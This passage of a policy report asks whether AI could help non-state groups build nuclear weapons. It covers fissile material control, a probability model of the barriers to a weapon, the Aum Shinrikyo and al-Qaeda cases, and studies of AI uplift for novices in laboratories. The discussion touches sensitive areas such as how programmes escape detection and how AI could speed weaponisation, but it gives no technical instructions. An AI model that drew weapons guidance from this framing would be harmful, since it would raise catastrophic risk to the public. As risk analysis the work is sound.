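Producing fissile material took much more of the wartime American effort than designing the bomb. The construction workforce at Hanford, the Washington State site that made the plutonium, peaked at about 45,000 in 1944, fifteen times the technical staff at Los Alamos a year later. Uranium enrichment took another huge complex, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Dennis notes that after a year of operation Oak Ridge had produced enough enriched uranium for only one bomb, the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and that a second uranium bomb would not have been ready until January 1946.

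These figures are higher than a later programme would need. Builders leave when a plant is finished, and the Americans were in a hurry and using methods that nobody had tried on such a scale. The plant that Livermore costed for the Nth Country Experiment was much smaller, but it was still an industrial project, and a group without a government's protection would have to keep such a project going for years.

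Allison and Herzog explain that producing fissile material requires large installations or gives off emissions that outsiders can detect. Weaponisation leaves much less to observe. Governments and inspectors have therefore long concentrated on production, both as the main constraint on a programme and as a warning sign. Monitoring production also covers every possible weapon, because all of them need fissile material.

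Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards at their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors visit the sites, review operating records, and use seals and cameras to monitor them between visits. This system was designed mainly for sites and material that governments had declared, and it largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors broader authority in countries that accept it.

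Inspectors are thus watching the stage that advice can change least, which is reassuring. However, if AI made weaponisation faster, they might see no sign of it. Suppose that a state already had enough fissile material and used AI to cut its remaining design work from two years to one. The amount of material in its stores would stay the same, so the inspectors' measurements would not show that their warning time was a year shorter.

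IAEA safeguards are also a check on governments. To keep fissile material from non-state groups, each country has to secure its own stocks, which is easier when there are fewer stocks to guard.

### The state of material control

Governments have spent three decades reducing the number of places that hold such material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, does much of this work. NNSA (2026) reports that since 1996 its staff and their predecessors have removed more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries, or confirmed what became of it. In an earlier announcement, NNSA counted 33 countries and Taiwan as free of highly enriched uranium.

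NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), an article from a nuclear security non-profit, gives a lower figure of 25 countries, which covers only the past two decades and also includes plutonium. In the spring of 2026, another country gave up the last of its civilian highly enriched uranium, the first to do so in eight years. Weapons-usable material remains in 24 countries.

Civilian demand for highly enriched uranium has also fallen. By the end of September 2025, the Department of Energy had converted 111 research reactors and isotope plants to other material or verified that they had closed. Around 2000, producers of a common medical isotope used 40 to 50 kilograms a year, and the major producers now use none.

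This work has reduced the number of places to guard much more than it has reduced the world's total stock. The Department of Energy has identified 19.7 tonnes of surplus American plutonium that it could offer to companies as reactor fuel. That is more than twice the material in NNSA's total since 1996. The department has also been told to halt most of a programme to dispose of surplus plutonium.

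The main official record of material that has gone astray is an IAEA database to which governments report voluntarily. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. The IAEA classed 359 as probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 3,147 were probably unconnected with either, and that the intent behind the other 1,120 was unclear.

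Most of these incidents have little to do with nuclear weapons. Only 14 per cent involved nuclear material, a category that includes uranium unsuitable for a weapon. Most of the rest involved other radioactive material, such as sources from hospitals and industry. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

The database is a poor guide to trends. The number of reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to governments reporting older incidents late. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The database also omits any loss that nobody noticed or that a government chose not to report. The record is consistent with a very small chance that a group obtains enough material for a weapon, but nobody can use it to calculate that chance.

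Material control also depends on continued funding. In its request for the 2027 financial year, the Department of Energy asked for 19 per cent less for the programme that removes and disposes of material, and 26 per cent less for the one that secures material and counters smuggling. Part of the first cut only reflects the transfer of a plutonium facility to another budget, and the programme's funding for removing material from other countries would rise by 83 per cent. The department attributes the second cut to greater efficiency and larger contributions from partner countries, an explanation that is harder to check from outside.

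### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the barriers combine. As before, *m* is the chance that a group obtains enough fissile material. Let *k* be the chance that it has or gains the necessary knowledge, given that it has the material, and let *o* be the chance that it can organise and finish the work, given both. The chance of success is then

P = *m* × *k* × *o*

The risk of detection has no separate factor because the authorities could stop the group at any stage, and each of the three numbers already includes that risk. The values in the table are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

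| Case | *m* | *k* | *o* | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three factors doubled | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 in 100,000 |
| Perfect knowledge, but material ten times harder to get | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |

Perfect knowledge raises the example group's chance of success tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. It cannot raise it further because *k* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Making any factor certain multiplies the chance of success by 1 divided by that factor. This multiplier is 10 for knowledge and 1,000 for material, so material is a far larger barrier than information for this group.

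The uplift, here 9 in 100,000, depends on *m*, although the tenfold increase does not. If governments made material ten times harder to get, the uplift from perfect knowledge would also be ten times smaller. The group's chance of success would then be the same as it was before either change (last row of the table). Better control of material therefore limits the harm that AI could do, even if nobody can control what the AI explains.

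### What the calculation hides

The second row of the table shows P if AI changes only knowledge. If AI instead doubled each of the three factors, P would rise eightfold, almost as much as with perfect knowledge. Advice seems least likely to affect *m*, but it could well affect *o*. Allison and Herzog write that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a programme has traditionally needed. If so, a group could manage with fewer members and would have less to organise.

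The factor *k* is also easy to misread, because it is the chance for a group that already has fissile material. Such a group would be very unusual and probably richer and more capable than most, so an estimate of *k* based on ordinary militants or students would be too low. Such a group would also have less to gain from AI, since its *k* would already be closer to 1.

The formula also covers only a single attempt, and more groups may try if the task looks easier. If ten groups tried, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1 in 10,000. If AI gave every group perfect knowledge and the number of groups grew to fifty, that chance would rise to about 1 in 200, or fifty times as high. Better knowledge would account for a factor of ten and the extra attempts for a factor of five.

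That figure is probably too high, even given the invented numbers. The forty newcomers had stayed out because the task looked too hard, so they may be less capable than the original ten, and every attempt gives the authorities another chance to notice something. But the number of attempts depends on what people believe about AI. Exaggerated claims about what a model can do might persuade some people to try even if the model wouldn't help them.

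### Tacit knowledge as delay

A probability of success also doesn't measure how long success takes, which is what Dennis's "show slower" is about. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare the effect of missing tacit knowledge to friction, which makes movement slower and harder but not impossible. By this analogy, missing tacit knowledge would not stop a strong enough effort, such as a state's, but it could stop a weak one entirely.

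Dennis thinks the delay is valuable because it gives others time to detect a programme and respond with diplomacy, economic pressure or other measures. He observes that most efforts against proliferation have tried to intercept or destroy materials and technology, and suggests that governments could also interrupt the spread of tacit knowledge. The United States has tried this by running programmes to discourage former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills. He accepts that it will be difficult to stop a country that has resources, time and a civilian nuclear industry and makes the bomb a priority, and gives North Korea as his example.

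Delaying a weapons programme protects people only if something stops the programme before it succeeds. Iraq's progress was slow enough that it still had no bomb in 1991, when a war over Kuwait opened the country to inspectors. The delay proved extremely useful, but this was largely luck, because safeguards had missed most of the programme while it was under way.

In another invented example, a project has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each year. Its chance of going unnoticed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, over ten years and 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, over five. Finishing in half the time would therefore make the project about three times as likely to go unnoticed.

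The tenfold limit in the earlier example therefore held only because *o* stayed fixed. If perfect knowledge also shortened the work enough to triple *o*, from 0.1 to 0.3, P would rise thirtyfold, to 3 in 10,000. The extra gain would disappear if something else were delaying the project, as a shortage of plutonium may have delayed the Soviet one.

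## What have non-state groups tried, and where did they fail?

No non-state group is publicly known to have built a nuclear weapon or obtained enough fissile material for one. Two groups that wanted a weapon, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, left enough evidence to study. Both had money and some educated members. Neither got far enough to face the engineering problems that troubled the British and Soviet programmes, so their failures are better evidence about material and organisation than about the skill needed to build a bomb.

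### Aum Shinrikyo

In March 1995 members of the Aum cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Aum claimed up to 65,000 members, most of them in Russia, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Most of the officials and experts the Senate staff interviewed put the total between 40,000 and 60,000. Senator Sam Nunn, citing that inquiry, said that Aum had also been seeking nuclear technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*.

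Nuclear war was central to the beliefs of Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted that a US nuclear attack on Japan would set off Armageddon in 1996. Yet the cult put most of its effort into chemical and biological weapons. Eurasia Review's *Aum Shinrikyo In Pursuit Of Nuclear Weapons* suggests that its recruits' expertise may have influenced this choice, since it had about 300 scientists with degrees in subjects such as medicine, biochemistry and genetic engineering. This explanation of the cult's motives is plausible but speculative.

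Aum's nuclear effort failed first at obtaining fissile material. Historians can be fairly confident of this because Japanese police arrested about 400 members after the subway attack, and the investigations and trials would probably have revealed any fissile material the group held. Aum's scientists therefore never had the chance to show whether they could have used it.

It is harder to explain why Aum, which was rich and strongly interested in nuclear weapons, made so little progress towards one. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical work together, blame unchecked fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership. But the same leaders oversaw the chemical work, which did produce a weapon that killed people, so poor leadership can't be the whole explanation. The most obvious difference between the two projects is that a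 nuclear weapon needs fissile material.

### What secrecy does to learning

Scholars studying skill have used Aum's biological programme more than any other part of the cult's history. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, writes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the cult spent six years and about $10 million on the programme and failed at every stage. In an earlier article, also titled *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that intangible factors such as skill held back small programmes, including Aum's, as well as large ones. She adds that secrecy makes matters worse by restricting how knowledge spreads.

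The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* explains how secrecy can hinder a weapons programme. The first priority of a secret programme is to avoid discovery, so its leaders divide the work and limit what each person knows. People who are stuck may then never learn that a colleague has solved the problem, as happened in Iraq. Leaders also choose people they trust not to defect, who may not know the subject. In South Africa's bioweapons programme, for example, a dentist with no background in biology came to run one of the facilities. A manager who lacks expertise can also use the secrecy to hide his failures, which prevents others from learning from them.

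Fear has a similar effect. Lynn Eden, introducing a discussion of the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, writes that how well people share tacit knowledge depends partly on whether they are managed by trust or by tyranny. She also points to Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists gave their rulers unrealistic timetables. Members of Aum, a cult that killed its enemies, probably spoke no more freely to Asahara, but the published evidence of fear is better for Iraq than for Aum.

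Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main point about Aum in the interview is that the people who worked on its biological weapons had almost no relevant expertise, and the head of the programme had trained in a part of biology that didn't help him. The cult reportedly had scientists with biology degrees, which is hard to reconcile with her account unless a degree was of little use for this work or the leaders gave the work to the wrong people. She thinks both happen in secret programmes. A group also loses what it has learned when it changes plans, because experience with one organism is of little use with the next. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief*, a summary from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that repeated failures did not deter the cult.

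Aum's success with sarin complicates the argument. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and letters from the cult's former leaders, in a project led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Danzig thinks tacit knowledge matters more in biology than in chemistry, which would explain why Aum did better with chemicals. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, reply that it matters in every field. Both views can be right, since a skill may be necessary in two fields but much harder to acquire in one.

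Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that uranium and plutonium behave predictably, whereas living organisms do not, so nuclear programmes avoid one of the main causes of failure in biological ones. But they still face the material barrier, and she thinks secrecy harms learning in nuclear, chemical and biological programmes alike.

Her interviewer reasonably objected that most of those who have tried to make such weapons were dictators or cults, and their organisations may have failed because such people run things badly. If so, a better-managed group might succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the need for secrecy would also hamper competent scientists, because any leader in hiding has to put loyalty first. Her answer is convincing up to a point, but it doesn't separate the effects of secrecy from those of bad leadership. Aum was both secretive and eccentric, and a single case can't show how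 a secretive group with sensible leaders would have done.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda became interested in nuclear weapons in the 1990s, while it was based in Sudan. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, says that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium there and that a test found it to be genuine. The 9/11 Commission reported instead that the group had apparently bought the material and then discovered it was bogus. Even if the uranium was genuine, it may not have been fissile material.

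In August 2001, al-Qaeda's leaders met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. What the scientists could have contributed is disputed. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Pakistani officials have said that the scientists lacked the specific knowledge to help build a weapon. One senior official said that such a project would take "dozens and dozens of people" and that passing on the technology would take 50 to 60 years. That is far longer than Pakistan itself had needed. Pakistan's government also had reason to play the affair down, and other Pakistani officials told the *New York Times* not to take the denials at face value. But the senior official's claim that the work takes dozens of people agrees with the histories of state programmes, in which even an experienced designer knew only part of the work.

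The best official account is *Case Study*, the al-Qaeda chapter of a US commission's 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. It compares what American agencies had believed before the invasion of Afghanistan with what soldiers and investigators found there. Documents found there confirmed that al-Qaeda was interested in weapon design. Pakistani scientists had discussed devices that would need uranium or other hard-to-obtain materials, and one manual covered ideas about nuclear fuel and weapons that were already public. In May 2002, experts from the CIA and the Department of Energy found no credible information that al-Qaeda had obtained fissile material or a weapon.

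Material was again the first barrier, so nobody found out what al-Qaeda could have done with it. American agencies thought the group could make at least a crude device if it had the material, which puts them on the more pessimistic side of the old dispute about crude weapons. But the commission harshly criticised the analysis behind such judgements. A CIA assessment from November 2001 gave important conclusions about the group's expertise without explaining their basis. The agencies appear to have been right that Osama bin Laden had no nuclear weapon, but their analysts had reached that conclusion without any hard data.

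Experts also disagree about what would have happened without the invasion. Albright (2002), in *Al Qaeda's Nuclear Program*, judged that the group had developed only limited technical capabilities in Afghanistan but would probably have acquired nuclear weapons eventually if it had stayed. Harmouch goes further, saying that al-Qaeda did not lack technical capability and crediting American and allied counterterrorism with preventing an attack. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, makes a similar claim in her article, though he was describing his own agency's success.

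The invasion clearly ended the work in Afghanistan, and detection and disruption have made it harder to restart. But some of Harmouch's own evidence doesn't fit her claim about capability. She writes that al-Qaeda's anthrax project had not produced a usable weapon before 2001, and compares this with the gaps in skill that held back Aum. If a group with a sanctuary, laboratories and trained staff was still struggling with anthrax, its enemies were probably not the only obstacle to its building a nuclear weapon.

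Mowatt-Larssen led the American government's search for weapons of mass destruction after the 2001 attacks, and in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* he takes al-Qaeda's efforts very seriously. According to the Deccan Herald, he thinks its leaders were patient and far more sophisticated than people commonly believe. He has also called the programme methodical, professional and "highly compartmentalized". He meant compartmentalization as a sign of competence, and it may well have protected the group from spies. On Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, it would also have made it harder for members to learn.

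Harmouch thinks the danger has grown again because al-Qaeda has regained safe havens while American intelligence has lost track of them. She quotes a book in which one of al-Qaeda's late leaders claimed "significant strides" in nuclear research. The claim is propaganda, and the group has good reason to exaggerate. She also argues that new technology has lowered the barriers, but nearly all her examples involve biological weapons, chemical weapons or drones, and they don't show that fissile material has become easier to get.

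### How likely is an attack?

The commission found that American analysts had split over this question by 2000. Some who studied state programmes thought their counterterrorism colleagues were exaggerating the threat, because non-state groups had little technology and Afghanistan had few resources. The counterterrorism analysts were thinking about cruder weapons. Outside government, the argument has gone on for more than twenty years and depends a good deal on what people assume about skill.

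Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard (not the Allison who wrote with Herzog about AI), wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that a nuclear attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not. His colleague Matthew Bunn published a mathematical model in 2006 that gave a 29 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years, though he presented his inputs as illustrations. Both want governments to focus on securing fissile material at its source, because they think a capable, well-organised group with enough of it could plausibly make a crude weapon.

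On these assumptions, weakening the skill barrier would change little for the most capable groups, which would already have enough skill. It would matter more for less capable groups, so it might increase the number worth worrying about. Allison seems to have had a similar idea when he said, in a remark Harmouch quotes, that terrorists had mostly been "technically challenged" and that the situation could change overnight if they ceased to be. That gives skill a bigger role than his emphasis on material suggests.

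John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the danger of nuclear terrorism is tiny. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he lists about twenty hurdles a group would have to clear, and multiplies the chances as in the earlier worked example. A group with an even chance at each hurdle would succeed about once in a million attempts, and a group with a one-in-three chance at each would succeed about once in 3.5 billion. Several hurdles depend on skill, since the group has to find technically able people, keep them together and have them build a working device.

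The result is sensitive to those assumptions. If five of the twenty hurdles were mainly about skill, and something raised the group's chance at each of those five from 50 to 90 per cent, its overall chance would rise about nineteenfold, to 1 in 55,000. That would still be small, because the other fifteen hurdles would be as hard as before. A more basic problem is how finely to divide the task. Splitting one hurdle into two, with an even chance at each, halves the estimated risk even though the task itself hasn't changed. The hurdles are also related, since a group able to get fissile material would probably do better than average at the later ones.

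Michael Levi, a physicist by training who worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, also stresses how many things can go wrong for the plotters. He uses the point in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) to argue for better defences, whereas Mueller uses it to argue that the fear is overblown. No single border check or police investigation is reliable, but the plotters have to get past all of them. If four defences each had an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping a plot, together they would stop it 76 per cent of the time.

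Levi assumes that the plotters have limited skill, make mistakes, and may give up or settle for something easier. A group that made fewer mistakes would give the authorities fewer chances to notice it. If that halved each of the four defences' chance of stopping a plot, to 15 per cent, together they would stop only 48 per cent of plots. So greater skill could weaken several defences at once, even those that have nothing to do with information.

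No nuclear terrorist attack has happened, which counts against Allison's forecast but does not settle how high the risk was. If the chance had been 29 per cent in each of the two decades since Bunn's article, there would still have been an even chance of no attack. The record is just as compatible with Mueller's view. Governments also spent those years securing nuclear material, partly at the urging of Allison and Bunn, so nobody can say how much of the absence of attacks is due to the difficulty of the task and how much to the precautions.

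### Plans that left no trace

Two groups are a very small sample, and the evidence about them survives because of unusual events. Police arrested Aum's leaders after the group attacked a subway, and an army overran al-Qaeda's bases and collected its papers. According to NTI, little information was available about Aum's biological work until researchers interviewed its senior members, some of them on death row. Japan executed thirteen Aum members in 2018, so researchers can't ask them new questions.

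Aum and al-Qaeda also failed before capable AI existed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum as an example of a group that could do far more harm with AI, but its argument is about biological weapons, for which material is less of an obstacle. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a consensus that more advanced AI would increase the risk of catastrophic terrorism. That consensus is about terrorism in general, and we cannot determine from the two groups' experience how much of it applies to nuclear weapons.

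Intelligence agencies may have missed some nuclear efforts, in which case groups have tried more often than the record suggests. Al-Qaeda's biological programme ran for two years at several sites before September 2001, and a counterterrorism official told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" its size and scope. They learned of it largely from a few papers found in Afghanistan. Other groups may have considered a nuclear weapon, seen that they had no way to get the material, and dropped the idea early. Those decisions would be some of the best evidence of how well the barriers work, but they would have left little trace.

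## Can AI supply what documents leave out?

Most of the evidence about what AI models can teach comes from biology, where researchers can lawfully put novices in a laboratory, give some of them a model and publish the results. Aum and al-Qaeda failed before capable models existed, so their failures don't show what a model could have taught them. The biology results appear to differ across Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational knowledge, which people could explain but don't; somatic knowledge, which lies in the body; and collective knowledge, which belongs to a community.

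### Things nobody thought to mention

Language models learn mainly from text, and relational knowledge is what people left out of the text. But because different people leave out different things, a detail missing from a journal article may appear in a student's thesis, a manufacturer's manual or an old forum argument. A newcomer would have to know what to look for, whereas a model trained on all of these can supply the detail when he describes what went wrong.

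In his article on the sapphire crystals, Collins distinguished between kinds of knowledge that visitors pick up in someone else's laboratory. Some of it had gone unsaid because of what he calls mismatched salience, in which the expert and the learner worry about different variables and the learner doesn't know what to ask. AI should help most with this kind, because it can answer follow-up questions and may notice a mistake in the learner's account that the learner would never have asked about.

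Another of Collins's categories, which looks much harder for a model, covers habits that experts don't realise matter and that visitors copy without either of them noticing. Experts couldn't have written these habits down, but a model can recover some of them from records of what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from 700 short written conversations between mathematics tutors and young pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, work out the steps behind the experts' replies. They then gave its guidance to some people who had never tutored mathematics, and gave other novices guidance from interviews with expert tutors. The model's guidance brought novices closer to the experts'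 standard than the experts' own guidance did.

The model needed examples of experts at work, because the benefit came from guidance based on the conversations. Tutoring by text also suits this approach, because the transcript contains everything the tutor does. The builders of the first TEA lasers left no comparable record of their habits.

### Novices at the bench

Physical skill is harder to pass on in words. The best evidence on whether a model can help with it comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers set them five molecular biology tasks, such as keeping human cells alive in culture, and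 told them only the goals. The novices had to work out for themselves what steps to take, which materials to request and how to use the equipment.

Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an interest in the outcome, but the funders had no authority over the design.

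The main measure was whether a novice completed a core sequence of three tasks. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Core sequence, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
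| Cell culture alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no measurable difference to the core sequence, but so few people finished it that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced success but is unlikely to have tripled it. The AI group also got further through the work, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

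The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard, because mentors traditionally teach sterile technique and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Videos can show movements that text can't describe, though learners still have to practise them. So people can learn at least some physical skills from strangers without an apprenticeship or AI.

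Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make this argument more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They belong to SecureBio, a group that studies biological risk, and draw on about sixty years of laboratory experience among its staff. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They estimate that a novice learns the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing new kinds of failure takes years. The cell culture result fits this well. However, about 94 per cent of the novices failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, so learning the separate skills quickly does not guarantee finishing a longer piece of work.

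Smaller trials add little evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two others from 2025 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One, by Anthropic, had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other, a Los Alamos pilot, had ten participants, five in each group. Its results tended to favour AI, but the sample was far too small to be conclusive.

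### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The trial seemed at first to confirm that hands-on skill was the obstacle. One task included a step that needed no manual skill, in which the novices had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the researchers recorded 56 as choosing correctly, but only 12 completed the lab work that followed.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Many of the 56 participants had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used an unsuitable method. They counted 29 participants who could have succeeded, of whom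 12 did, giving a success rate in the lab of 41 per cent rather than the 21 per cent for all 56.

If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as the people who actually did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, much of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was a failure of explicit knowledge. The models had frequently given wrong advice on a problem that a computer can solve, and the novices couldn't tell that the advice was wrong.

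Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. But better advice would only have helped more people reach the bench, where more than half of those with a workable plan still failed.

### Good marks on paper

Written tests had led people to expect more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent on a test of how to troubleshoot virology experiments, while expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent. o3 did better than 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. One of the trial's senior authors explains in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that they ran the trial because nobody knew whether such scores meant that a novice could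 do the work.

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on an international AI safety report, takes the same scores more literally, describing them as a leap from information to "tacit, hands-on knowledge" that once took years in a laboratory to acquire. This conflates two kinds of knowledge. A question about why an experiment failed tests relational knowledge, the kind an experienced virologist could have told you, and the model did very well on it. But the person who wrote the question had already noticed what was wrong and put it into words, which a novice at the bench has to do himself.

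A study of novices who worked only on written and computer tasks shows the size of the gap more clearly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 novices with and without models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

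The two studies used different people and different tasks, and the computer-based study didn't test how its participants would perform in a laboratory. But a fourfold gain in written scores and no clear gain in laboratory work are hard to explain if written scores measure practical ability. Test designers have begun to respond. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, on the grounds that tests built from figures chosen for publication may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

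### Machines with the skill built in

A person who lacks a physical skill can also use a robot that has it. Robots improved quickly in 2026. In November Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model for controlling robots. It reported that a humanoid robot running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, though this was a proof of concept on one kind of job. General-purpose language models can also control a robot, but less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

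Reliability matters more as the work gets longer. If a procedure had 20 steps and a robot got each one right 96 per cent of the time, it would complete all of them without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time. It could do much better if it noticed its mistakes and tried again, but noticing them is part of the skill the procedure requires.

Laboratories are also less orderly than production lines. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model for laboratory robots that its developers tested mostly in simulation and on only four real tasks, using a single robot arm. They call the gap between these results and a system anyone would trust with a real experiment "substantial", because equipment drifts, materials vary and things fail in ways no test anticipates. Automated laboratories already run around the clock, but people still have to fix them, as the title of Sisson (2026) indicates, *Robots run the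 experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

A person also has to teach the machine. *BioAgent* (2026) reports on a laboratory system that started with no skills and learned 20 for its first task, which took 180 demonstrations and six hours of a person's time. For a second task, it reused 17 of those skills unchanged and needed less than two hours of help. Once a machine has learned a skill, its makers can copy it to other machines, which is not possible with a technician's manual skill. This is black-boxing, and as in earlier cases, it will advance most where there is a lawful market and people are willing to teach the machines.

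### Knowing what to do next

Collins thought collective knowledge would be the hardest kind for machines to acquire, and he has defended this view through several generations of AI. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the argument from his 1990 book on expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from human experts. In 2018 he granted that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, is good at recognising patterns but denied that it acquires the social understanding that intelligence depends on. In 2026 he and a co-author, Thorne, turned to language models. They argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, and that models cannot currently access those conversations. They think much of language models' apparent progress comes from people writing down and formalising more of what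 they say, so the intelligence still belongs to the people.

Collins also led an experiment on the problem. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), his team gave customised versions of ChatGPT a set of fringe papers from viXra, an online archive that accepts work that mainstream journals ignore. A physicist in the field would know to disregard such papers without reading them closely. The experiment is an imperfect test of whether an ordinary model would also disregard them, because the researchers instructed the customised versions how to use the papers.

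Philosophers define tacit knowledge in different ways. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding argues that language models can have it in Martin Davies's sense, in which a system behaves according to rules that it represents but never states. If Budding is right, a model can hold knowledge that it did not copy from any sentence. But Davies's definition does not require membership of a community, so Collins could accept Budding's argument without changing his own.

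*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) comes closer to measuring the judgement that Collins has in mind. It uses 20 tasks built from the private records of real research in drug discovery and genetics. In each task, a model receives everything the scientists knew at a certain moment and must decide what to do next. Its answer counts as right if it matches what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both leading models in the autumn of 2026, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The five models tested were much better at saying what a measurement was than at choosing or ranking options (47 per cent against 21), and none met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

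The researchers revisited five decisions that every model had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each, pointing towards evidence it already had. It then got all five right. One hint read, "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." The models had enough knowledge of biology but were poor at identifying what deserved attention. That skill is close to what the weapons designers called judgement, and a good supervisor supplies much the same thing in passing comments.

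The hints can support either side. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote them, so Collins could say that the intelligence lay with the humans. But if one sentence can supply the missing judgement, that judgement may not be far out of reach, and developers could train models on many more records of this kind. Reilly and colleagues hope so because their company sells such data, which also gives it an interest in showing that models need it. A laboratory's own decision is also an imperfect standard, because a different choice might have worked equally well.

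### The missing-data argument

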